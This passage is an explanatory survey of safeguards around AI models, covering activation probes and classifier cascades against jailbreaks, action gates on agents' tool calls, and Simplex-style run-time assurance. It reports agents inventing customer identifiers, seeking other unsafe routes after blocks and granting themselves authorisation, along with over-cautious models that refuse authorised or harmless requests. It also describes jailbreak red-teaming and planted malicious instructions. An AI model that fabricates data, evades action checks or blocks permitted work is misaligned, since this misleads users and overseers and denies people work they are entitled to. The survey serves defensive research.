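The list a_t contains the activations from every layer at token t. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many.

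A probe tested on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks did almost as well as a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, when both were set to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat conversations. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two tended to make different mistakes, and combining them caught more attacks than using either alone.

In the production system, a probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the answer unfolds. If the score crosses a first threshold, the system *escalates* the exchange to a classifier trained from Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

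z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the system blocks an answer when the combined score z is above 0. If the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −3, then z is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the system lets the answer continue.

Anthropic ran this system on production traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, meaning its decisions did not affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99 percent of those exchanges. The full system flagged 0.05 percent of all traffic for refusal.

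### What a cascade saves and what it misses

A *cascade* runs a low-compute check on everything and a high-compute one only on the cases the first check flags. Before they added the probe, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade from two language-model classifiers, the first about a third the size of the second. The table compares this cascade with the other designs. Compute is relative to their version of the original system, and the last column gives high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attack queries.

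| System | Screening compute | Production traffic refused | Vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.00878 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.00505 |

These figures are relative to the compute used by the original screening design, not the compute used to run Claude. If the original design added about 24 percent to the compute needed to run the model, as estimated in 2025, the newest design would add less than 1 percent.

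Let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of checking one exchange at each stage, and e the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. The average cost is:

C = c₁ + e × c₂

In the cascade of two language models, about 10 percent of traffic reached the second stage, so with c₂ = 1 and c₁ = 1/3, C is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77 percent of this because it runs on everything. The table shows a larger reduction, from 150 to 27.8 percent, but much of it came from a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier, which cut compute threefold by itself. Replacing the first stage with a probe brings c₁ close to zero. With 5.5 percent of traffic escalated, C falls to 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the drop from 27.8 to 3.5 percent in the table.

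The price is that the system can block a harmful exchange only if the first stage escalates it. The detection coverage of the cascade is therefore a product:

D = P(escalated | harmful) × P(blocked | harmful and escalated)

If the first stage escalates 90 percent of harmful exchanges and the second blocks 98 percent of those, the cascade catches 88 percent. Even a perfect second stage could not raise this above 90 percent. Developers therefore set the first threshold low, since an unnecessary escalation uses some compute but usually doesn't lead to a refusal. With a probe as the first stage, they could escalate twice as much traffic and still use about a quarter of the compute that the two-model cascade needs. A lower threshold helps little when the probe scores a harmful exchange the same as a harmless one.

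The vulnerability rates in the table are based on very small counts: 13, 2, 5 and 1. Attackers found one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the newest system. At the original system's rate they would have found about four, but chance alone would produce one or none about 12 percent of the time. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, where the original rate would have given about 19. This is reasonable evidence that judging the whole exchange helps, although the attackers' questions and rewards also changed between tests. The evidence is not enough to rank the three newer systems. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Nobody found one for the newest system in about 1,700 hours of attacks.

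Cunningham and colleagues contrast the newest system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent reported in 2025, but their own version of the original design refused only 0.073 percent of production traffic. The newest system refuses slightly more than the two systems before it. These rates also include correct blocks, so they do not measure how often the system refuses a harmless request.

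### Screening at Google, OpenAI and Reflection AI

Google runs probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind these probes and covers only the screening of requests. The researchers tested a cascade with two thresholds. It passes a request if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold and classifies it as an attack if the score is at or above the upper one. A language model classifies the requests that score in between. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, a high probe score always leads to a second check.

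The language model judged only about 8 percent of requests. The cascade had a lower error score than either the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty was large. The score counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare.

A probe that averaged its scores over the whole request missed 99 percent of long attacks, because averaging diluted the signal from a short harmful passage. Probes that used the highest scores instead avoided this problem, but one of them flagged 82 percent of long harmless requests. Kramár and colleagues settled on a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Although they trained it only on short requests, it missed 3 percent of long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of long harmless requests. It missed 42 percent of harmful requests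 that another language model had rewritten to disguise their purpose, while Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier missed 21 percent. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

OpenAI also added classifiers that use activations in July 2026. They monitor the two more capable models in the GPT-5.6 family and can stop an unsafe answer partway through, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The company also scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe outputs in real time. It reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on the top model block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. This figure does not measure how many of the blocks are correct, and OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards inconvenience ordinary users, who can retry a prompt on a less capable model.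 Anthropic was even more visibly cautious with Claude Fable 5, which at launch passed the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

For subjects such as biology, OpenAI has described using small, fast classifiers to flag everything related to the topic, harmful or not, and then a model called Safety Reasoner to check the flagged content against a written policy. A topic is probably harder to disguise than harmful intent, but the classifiers also flag ordinary biology homework. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16 percent of total compute. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* adds that Safety Reasoner sometimes runs in parallel with the answer to avoid a delay, and that the company can still intervene if the model finds something unsafe.

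Alfano and colleagues, at the company Reflection AI, built a probe that carries information forward from one token to the next, so each score also reflects the earlier conversation. They tested it on long sessions in which their model, Beam, worked with software tools. With the threshold set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless validation sessions, the probe detected 93.1 percent of the harmful parts, compared with 72.7 percent for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model used as a classifier. On single requests, language models did better than the probe when few false alarms were acceptable.

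A false-alarm rate of 5 percent would be far too high for a general chat service, but many of those harmless sessions were deliberately difficult. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56 percent at the same setting. That is still about eleven times the share of traffic that Anthropic's newest system refuses, but the two rates are not directly comparable because a session can contain many exchanges.

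The probe also slows the server by more than its computation alone would, because the server has to hold back each token until its score arrives. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on the same processor as Beam reduced output by 4.8 percent and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the loss of output to 0.6 percent.

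Alfano and colleagues then replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. The attackers had designed these attacks without feedback from the probe, so they might do better against a system that uses it. Even without that feedback, they got at least one successful attack past the probe for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested.

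## Checking an AI agent's actions before they run

An AI agent can issue refunds, cancel bookings and delete files by itself, whereas a chatbot's answer has no effect until somebody acts on it. The agent acts through *tool calls*, structured requests that name a piece of software and supply its inputs. An *action gate* is an enforcer that intercepts each proposed call and either allows or blocks it. Simple rules are often enough, because checking a refund amount is much easier than judging the meaning of a paragraph, as text classifiers must.

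### One refund through a gate

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has offered such a gate to all its customers since March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the gate works outside the agent's code, so security staff can write rules without changing the agent. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that only a user named John may use, for refunds of $500 or less, although the written rule requires the amount to be below 500.

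Suppose an agent working for John proposes a $750 refund for a defective product, the amount that AWS uses to test a refund rule:

1. The gate intercepts the call before it reaches the refund tool.
2. It reads who is making the request, which tool the agent wants and what inputs the agent supplied.
3. It looks for a rule that permits the call. The user and the tool match, but 750 is not below 500.
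4. No rule permits the call, so the gate refuses it and the refund tool never runs.

Refusal is the default, and in AWS's system a rule that forbids a call also overrides any rule that permits it.

Even this short rule contains a mistake. The company wanted to allow refunds of $500 or less, but the rule permits only amounts below 500, so it falsely blocks a refund of exactly $500. The rule also checks each call separately. If a customer asks for two refunds of $375 on the same order, both pass. The gate would need the history of earlier refunds to catch this.

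Other rules depend on the current state of a database. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function of three things:

g(tool, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

Their cancellation gate looks up an airline booking to see whether its fare allows a refund, so lying to the agent about the booking doesn't help a customer. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that also checks earlier events. It can require that the agent looked up an order before changing it and that the customer confirmed the exact change. Text in a tool's output never counts as confirmation, because an attacker may have planted it.

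A gate can also check a proposal against the agent's stated reasons for it. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system for managing cloud servers that does this. In their own test, policy rules stopped 93 percent of unsafe proposals and the check against stated reasons stopped the other 7 percent, with a typical delay of 12.4 milliseconds.

### Trigger, condition and response

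*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing rules that check an agent's actions before they run. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a proposed money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. A transfer to the user's son runs immediately, while one to a new colleague with the same first name waits for approval.

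The language offers four responses: stop the agent, ask a person, have the model re-examine its plan, or run a substitute action. AWS's rule blocks the $750 refund, but a rule that required a supervisor's approval would let a justified refund go ahead.

Wang and colleagues tested their rules on an agent that writes and runs code, giving it instructions designed to cause trouble. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The paper's headline figure of over 90 percent apparently leaves out two categories in which the rules flagged nothing because the agent's code did not contain the relevant fault. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless. In another test, on an agent that controls a robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task, and the success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62 to 54.26 percent.

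The researchers wrote these rules for the kinds of danger in the test, so the results give little evidence of how well rules would catch dangers that nobody anticipated. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a tenth of the code cases. Those rules caught 87 percent of the risky code in the remaining cases, which suggests that rules can at least cover new examples of a known danger.

When the gate fails, designers must choose whether to let the call run or block it, as they must when a classifier score arrives late. Reddy and colleagues let the call run if a gate crashes, while Sankar and colleagues refuse any call they cannot evaluate. The right choice depends on the tool, since a flight search can safely run unchecked but a bank transfer should not.

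### What the agent is told after a block

If a gate blocks a call without explaining why, the agent has to guess what was wrong. Sankar and colleagues measured the effect of adding an explanation, using τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. They ran five models from the Qwen family, with 278 episodes per model in each condition. When the gate reported only that a call had not run, it blocked 271 calls from one of the smaller models, which was attempting 141 distinct actions. When the gate also returned the broken rule and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange", it blocked 144 calls from the same model, for 104 distinct actions.

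Across all five models, the share of denied actions that agents later carried out properly rose from 5.5 to 9.1 percent. That share could not reach 100 percent because the policy forbids some of the actions altogether. Task success was 72.7 percent with no gate, 68.9 percent with a bare denial and 70.9 percent with an explanation. The two-point gain from explaining the denial could be due to chance.

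In *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), the gate also returns a suggested next step. In one example, a company's travel manual requires a distance check before any booking. If the agent tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago without that check, the gate blocks the booking, quotes the rule and returns a distance check with both cities filled in.

Sankar and colleagues also tried computing corrected calls. Their program found a permitted version of 88 of the 252 calls that the gate had refused because of a wrong input, mostly by sending a refund to the customer's original payment method. They ran it only on recordings of finished episodes, so its effect on task success is unknown.

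### Rules, plans, trial runs and other models

Some gates use methods other than fixed rules to decide whether an action may run. MENTOR plans ahead, and *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) first tries each action in a simulated copy of the system. Other gates ask a second language model to judge the action.

| Method | What it needs to know | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules (AgentSpec) | Each danger in advance, and accurate facts about the call | A call that breaks a written rule does not run |
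| Planning ahead (MENTOR) | The procedure for the whole task | Every call it passes leaves a permitted way to finish |
| Trial run (SiLR) | How the real system will respond | Every action it passes met the safety test in simulation |
| Another model | The policy in ordinary language | Nothing, although engineers can measure its error rate |

The guarantee for fixed rules can be very strong. Sankar and colleagues wrote their gate in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that the gate allows a call only if the formal policy permits it. The proof assumes that the gate receives accurate facts and that every consequential call passes through it. It also doesn't show that the policy itself is well written.

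In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) found in their own system that these assumptions are easy to break. Their gate protects casualty records in a simulated military evacuation, but three tools could store a record without passing the location check. The agent could also grant itself an authorisation that a rule required. They fixed both faults, which a proof about the rules alone would not have revealed.

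They also tested a simple gate that checks each call without using history. It missed six of nine attack sequences and blocked calls in three of nine legitimate ones. Their full gate, which combines history, location and the content of messages, made no mistakes on the same 18 sequences. However, the researchers designed the attacks themselves and built the simple gate for comparison.

In MENTOR, a language model translates the manual into temporal logic, and a program then analyses the task as a game against the environment, as in the theory of shields. The gate uses the history so far to block any call after which the agent could no longer finish the task within the rules. It also stops the agent from declaring the task done while the booking is still outstanding. These guarantees apply to the translated manual, which may differ from the original. Another language model has to convert free-text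 tool outputs into facts, and it may misread them.

Anand and colleagues compared several gates on the same tasks. They ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs succeeded. For Gemma 4, an open Google model, the results in two of the test's domains were:

| Gate | Operations | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 16% |
| Another model as judge | 28% | 19% |
| Fixed rules (AgentSpec) | 62% | 19% |
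| MENTOR | 72% | 40% |

The standard errors are 5 to 7 percentage points, so MENTOR's lead over fixed rules is clear in retail but not in operations. The researchers who developed MENTOR also created the benchmark. Llama 3.1, a weaker model, sometimes had trouble following MENTOR's advice. For such models, the researchers developed a version that prevents the model from generating the names of forbidden tools.

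Trial runs are useful when an action's effects are hard to write down as rules. Zhou and colleagues consider a power grid that already has overloaded lines and needs several actions to recover. A gate that allows only actions that make the grid completely safe would block every first step, and the agent recovered the grid in none of 21 episodes with such a gate. SiLR instead runs each proposed action on a copy of the simulator. It allows the action if no new line becomes overloaded and no existing overload grows by more than about 5 percent. The agent recovered the grid in all 21 episodes with SiLR's gate, and in only one without any gate.

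Checking only a single total score works less well. If two lines are each overloaded by 10 units and an action changes the overloads to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1. A gate that checks only the total allows the action, even though it nearly doubles the overload on one line. The best gate of this kind recovered 9 of the 21 episodes. On a broader set of 120 episodes, it recovered 96 and SiLR recovered all 120, so the smaller test exaggerates the difference.

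SiLR's guarantee doesn't prevent an overload from growing by almost half over eight steps, because its 5 percent allowance can accumulate. A more important limit is that the tests used the same simulator to make predictions and to stand in for the real grid, so every prediction was exact. A simulator is also little help to a customer-service agent that needs to predict how a person will reply to an email.

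A second language model can check an agent's actions without a simulator or formal rules, and it can judge matters that are hard to formalise, such as whether a message reveals something private. But it can also be wrong or unavailable, so *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) first checks calls against 170 rules and consults a model only about ambiguous ones. If the model is unreachable, a person or a second policy reviews the call. The system gave the expected verdict on 95 percent of the 300 scenarios in Yang's own benchmark.

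### Measured effects on safety and task success

In the best case, a gate makes an agent both safer and more successful. The airline software in τ²-bench carries out any well-formed request, even a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. Reddy and colleagues added four rule-based gates to gpt-4o-mini, an older, low-cost model, and ran 50 tasks five times each. Task success rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and a repeat with 750 runs per condition gave almost the same gain. With the stronger gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but the researchers did not repeat that experiment.

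Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 calls with no false blocks. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks, and the success rate rose by three percentage points when the researchers removed it. Gates did not help in the retail tasks, where the shop's software already rejects forbidden requests.

Kekatos and colleagues tested their gate with a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, as the planner. In half of the conditions, they planted a malicious instruction. There were only 12 episodes per condition:

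| | Reached a forbidden state, no gate | Reached a forbidden state, with gate | Calls refused per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2.4 |
| Benign | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4.6 |

The gate therefore interfered more when nobody was attacking the agent. The planner could try again after each refusal, so these numbers do not measure failed tasks. The sample is also so small that zero in 12 is compatible with a true rate of up to 24 percent.

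A larger experiment replaced the language model with a simple program built to deliver a casualty's record as fast as possible. The program was not given the rules on sharing the record. Without the gate, it delivered the record in all 400 episodes but broke the rules in 77 percent of them. With the gate, it never broke the rules and delivered the record in 85 percent of episodes. In each of the 60 abandoned episodes, no permitted facility was within reach, so blocking the delivery was correct.

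*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports the most discouraging result. The study ran two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, through 2,970 customer-service episodes. In the gated versions, a second copy of the same model checked each proposed action and sent rejected ones back with a criticism. The gate intercepted up to 94 percent of forbidden proposals, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both correctly and without a violation. Checking and replanning also multiplied the text the models processed by 2.0 to 2.8.

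The rate of safe success was already between 0 and 2.6 percent without the gate, so the gate did not cause the low rate. The 94 percent refers to GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, where safe success rose from 0.0 to 0.6 percent when the checker had the policy rules. With the gate, that agent still completed about 21 percent of retail tasks, nearly all of them with a violation, usually a made-up identifier. In one episode without a gate, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test software accepted this.

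An audit found invented identifiers in 93.7 percent of this model's retail episodes, which is hard to reconcile with a 94 percent interception rate. At that rate, a checker correctly rejects about 16 violations for every one it misses, but the checkers in this study averaged only about 1.2 rejections per episode. The rate therefore probably excludes most of the invented identifiers.

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report this result and give it their lowest grade for certainty, partly because nobody has replicated it. They attribute it to agents finding other unsafe routes, and blocked agents do sometimes look for another way to reach the same goal. Sah and colleagues put more emphasis on agents' failure to come up with a safe alternative, which happened in nearly 85 percent of interventions.

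### Why enforcement helps some agents and not others

Blocking a bad step does not supply a good one. The effect on task success therefore depends on what would have happened without the block and on what the agent does after it. Let b be the share of tasks in which the gate blocks something, u the success rate of those tasks without the gate, and r their success rate with it. If the gate has no effect on other tasks, then:

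change in task success = b × (r − u)

In Reddy and colleagues' experiment with gpt-4o-mini, the gates blocked something in 26 of the 50 tasks, so b is 0.52. Success on these tasks rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent, which adds about 10 percentage points overall. The other two or so points of the gain came from tasks without a block and may be due to chance. A forbidden cancellation leaves the database in the wrong final state, so these tasks mostly failed without the gates, and blocking could turn few successes into failures.

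In the 400 evacuation episodes, b was 0.77 and u was 100 percent, because a delivery counted as a success even if it broke the rules. With the gate, r was 80.5 percent, so the gate changed the success rate by 0.77 × (80.5 − 100), or −15 points. If only permitted deliveries count, the gate raised success from 23 to 85 percent. The planner usually recovered because the researchers had programmed it to respond to each kind of refusal, by trying the next facility or requesting the missing authority. Sah and colleagues' models had to work out their own responses and rarely recovered.

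On τ²-bench, agents without Sankar and colleagues' gate made at least 33 forbidden changes, concentrated in 28 of 1,390 episodes. The gate prevented all such changes. This could improve task success only slightly because so few episodes were affected, but it matters if one of the changes is a fraudulent payment.

The choice of policy can matter more than the gate that enforces it. In a separate test on resisting attacks, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change it. The success rate fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent for direct attacks and from 53.1 to 12.5 percent for legitimate tasks. In the telecom domain, where legitimate tasks rarely require changes, task success stayed at about 75 percent while attack success fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent.

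Newer models can also be too cautious on their own. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5 percent of unauthorised tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7 percent of authorised tasks that looked risky. A method that adjusts such decisions to context at run time raised completion of authorised tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points across ten configurations. It also raised the blocking rate for unsafe actions by 5.4 points.

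## Signalling failure and handing over to the partner

A language-model agent can try another action after a refusal, but many components cannot produce a second answer, so a partner system has to take over. The partner can do so only if it detects the failure in time, which depends on how the component fails.

### Silence, a signal or a worse answer

A failing component may go silent, send an explicit failure signal, or return a worse result without warning. Silence may mean that the component has crashed, that it is still working, or that the network lost its reply, so the partner needs a time limit. Suppose that out of 1,000 demands, a component crashes on 10 and takes more than two seconds to answer another 10. A partner with a two-second limit takes over 20 times, half of them unnecessarily. A ten-second limit might avoid most of the unnecessary takeovers, but the partner would then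 take over only ten seconds after the component received a demand that crashed it.

Hobbs and colleagues suggest checking for missing "heartbeats", short messages that a component sends at regular intervals. A missing heartbeat can reveal a crash before anyone sends the component a request. However, heartbeats don't show whether the component's outputs are correct, since a program can keep sending them on schedule while producing wrong outputs.

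An explicit signal lets the partner start immediately and can include a reason for the failure. A crashed component can't send a signal, so it is safer to have a separate enforcer send it. The partner still needs a time limit in case the enforcer or the connection also fails.

| The partner receives | It can infer | It can respond by |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The component crashed or is slow, or the reply was lost | Waiting, then taking over when the time limit passes |
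| A failure signal | The component has no usable result for this demand | Taking over immediately or correcting the request |
| A worse result, unlabelled | Nothing, because it looks like a normal result | Using it, unless the partner has its own check |

A worse result can still be useful if the component marks it as worse. A robot that has lost a sensor might signal that it will work at half speed and lift nothing fragile, so that the rest of the factory can plan around those limits. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical systems, recommends setting explicit limits on what a system may do in each degraded mode, instead of treating the mode as normal operation with poorer performance.

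### Exceptions that separate bad requests from failures

The partner also needs to know whether the fault lies in the component or in the request. De C. Guerra and colleagues based their boiler wrappers on a standard model for reporting this, the *idealised fault-tolerant component*. Such a component responds to each request with a *normal response* containing the result, an *interface exception* if the request was invalid, or a *failure exception* if the request was valid but the component could not carry it out.

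A fourth message, the *internal exception*, stays inside the component. The component has one part for normal work and another for recovery. The normal part checks requests, detects errors and raises interface and internal exceptions. An internal exception starts the recovery part, which either repairs the problem and returns control to the normal part or sends a failure exception to the caller.

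If the boiler program requests an oxygen level of 0.5 when the maximum is 0.1, the normal part returns an interface exception, and the program should correct the number. Sending the same request to a backup controller would be pointless. If the request is valid but the controller doesn't reply, the normal part raises an internal exception, and the recovery part might try once more. If the retry works, the boiler program gets a normal response with no indication of the error. Otherwise, it gets a failure exception and should hand over to its partner.

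If the caller is itself a component of this kind, it can treat the failure exception as an internal problem and try to recover, and it reports a failure of its own only if recovery fails. In de C. Guerra and colleagues' design, a component finishes one request before it accepts the next, so the caller always knows which request an exception refers to.

### Two computers that check each other

This scheme works only if the component detects its own errors, which a faulty computer may fail to do. Aircraft designers therefore often use computers in pairs. In Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, for example, each flight-control computer has a command channel and a monitor channel with separate processors. Both calculate how far a control surface should move, but only the command channel moves it. If the two results differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the computer disconnects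 itself and another takes over.

The comparison shows that one channel is wrong but not which one, so the whole computer has to disconnect. Engineers allow small, brief differences because the channels don't read their sensors at exactly the same moment. When an output is wrong, the pair disconnects, which the next computer can detect even though it could not have recognised the wrong output. The comparison won't catch an error that both channels make, such as one caused by a mistake in their shared requirements.

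A pair also needs two ways of computing the right command. Engineers often use a neural network because no other method performs as well, and a simpler method's output would constantly differ from the network's, even when the network was right.

### Simplex and run-time assurance

The *Simplex architecture* avoids this problem because its monitor doesn't need to determine the right command. The monitor switches between an untrusted controller that performs well and a trusted backup that may perform less well.

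Lui Sha, who helped develop the design, explains the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Engineers have a fast sorting program that they cannot verify and a slow one that they can. They let the fast program rearrange a list but not add, change or delete anything on it. A checker then goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If the list is out of order, or if a timer runs out first, the slow program sorts it, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

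Control commands are harder to check because there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha requires only that the backup could still stabilise the system after the command, and the monitor gives any such command "the benefit of doubt". On the Boeing 777, this means the modern controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that its simpler backup can handle.

Engineers call the general approach *run-time assurance*. The standards organisation ASTM has published a version for aircraft, F3269, whose current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It was written mainly for drones and offers a route to approval for functions that engineers can't certify in the usual way. A manufacturer can also update the untrusted function after certification with less re-approval work. The main parts are:

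- the *complex function*, which is the untrusted component;
- an *input manager*, which checks data before the trusted parts use it;
- a *safety monitor*, which looks for misbehaviour and chooses a response;
- a *switch*, which carries out the monitor's choice;
- one or more *recovery functions*, which are the trusted backups.

A person can serve as the complex function or a recovery function. Everything except the complex function must meet the assurance level the task requires. If a steering error could destroy the aircraft, the monitor, switch and backup must all meet the highest level, even though the neural network that normally steers does not have to.

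*ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the drafting of the standard's current edition, explains that the complex function may operate only where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If a taxiing aircraft's monitor works at up to 20 knots but its backup can stop safely only from 15 knots or less, the engineers must either improve the backup or forbid the network to steer above 15 knots.

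They must also protect the trusted parts from the untrusted one. A malformed output from the network could crash a monitor that reads it directly, and the drafting group was still discussing whether such outputs should go through the input manager first. Sha requires more generally that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple software.

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) applies the F3269 layout to a simulated aircraft whose neural network estimates its position on the runway. The monitor ignores brief errors, which the steering controller corrects, but raises an alarm if a heading error of more than ten degrees lasts about ten seconds. The proposed fallbacks range from estimating the position using speed and direction to stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator.

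### The last moment to switch

Like the shield for the water tank, a Simplex monitor has to act before the system breaks a rule. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is still in an *allowed* state, but no driver could prevent the crash. The monitor therefore uses *recoverable* states, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as the allowed states from which the backup can keep the system within the same set from then on.

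Let R be the set of recoverable states. If the system is in state x and the component proposes command u, the monitor accepts the command only if

Reach(x, u) ⊆ R

Reach(x, u) contains every state the system could be in before the monitor can next switch. If the system starts in R, each accepted command leaves it in R. When the monitor rejects a command, the backup takes over from a state in R and keeps the system in R.

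*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways to perform the check. Engineers can shrink R by the furthest the system could move in one step and switch whenever the system leaves the smaller set, which is quick but cautious. They can simulate the proposed command for one step, as *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) does. If the system's response is uncertain, they can instead calculate every state it might reach.

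For a vehicle whose backup simply brakes, R is easy to work out. At speed v and with deceleration a, the braking distance is v²/(2a). If t seconds pass between the decision to switch and the moment when the brakes take hold, the vehicle first travels another v × t. At 10 m/s, with braking at 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the distance needed is:

d = v × t + v²/(2a) = 10 × 0.2 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 2 + 10 = 12 m

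The switch must start at least 12 metres before the limit. If it starts 11 metres before, the vehicle will stop one metre past the limit.

Twelve metres is enough only if the assumptions hold:

| Change | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 12 m |
| The monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds | 13 m |
| The component accelerates at 3 m/s² during the delay | 13.3 m |
| A wet road halves the braking to 2.5 m/s² | 22 m |
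| The speed is 20 m/s | 44 m |
| The partner is a person who needs five seconds to take over | 60 m |

In the second row, the vehicle travels another metre between checks. If the monitor accepted a command at 12.5 metres, the vehicle would be at 11.5 metres by the next check, which is too late. The wet road is the most worrying case, because a monitor set for dry roads would switch at 12 metres and the vehicle would overshoot by ten metres.

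A simple formula like this isn't available for most aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe a monitor that instead simulates the backup while the system is running. The current state counts as recoverable if the simulated path breaks no rule and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as a parked position for a car or a holding circle for an aeroplane. The F-16's ground-collision system predicts its own recovery manoeuvre in this way and acts when the predicted path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain. Noise and errors in the model make these predictions less accurate the further ahead the monitor has to look.

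Switching much too early is also a mistake. In a 1995 study for the F-16 system, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. In the system's requirements, they ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Hobbs and colleagues consider this ranking critical to the system's acceptance.

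### Better backups

A weak backup makes a Simplex system switch early, because the backup can recover from fewer states. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this by giving a path-following robot several backup controllers. They work out in advance which states each one can recover from under different conditions. While the robot drives, the monitor combines those results for the current conditions and can switch between the component and a backup, or between backups. The system stayed safe when the researchers injected faults, and it protected a real robot steered by a learned controller. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

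Some useful backup controllers are too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks at run time. The monitor accepts a plan from the main or backup controller only after verifying it, and keeps the last verified plan to fall back on. In one simulation, neural networks flew groups of F-16s without collisions, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The checks require more computation during operation, and a slow check can cause a missed deadline.

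The definition of "recoverable" can also include being able to complete the trip. A delivery vehicle that can always stop safely may still take a detour that leaves it too little fuel to finish. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a check that a command still allows the vehicle to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

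*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, supporting a person or holding something hot. Such a robot may need to put its load down or retreat slowly instead, and the monitor has to switch to that fallback early enough for the robot to complete it.

A human partner needs more information than an alarm gives. The survey recommends that a handover message state the current situation, the hazard, the task in progress, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time left to respond. The system should also record whether the person has actually taken control. Otherwise, the person may believe that the machine is still in control after it has disengaged.

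### Outputs that never arrive

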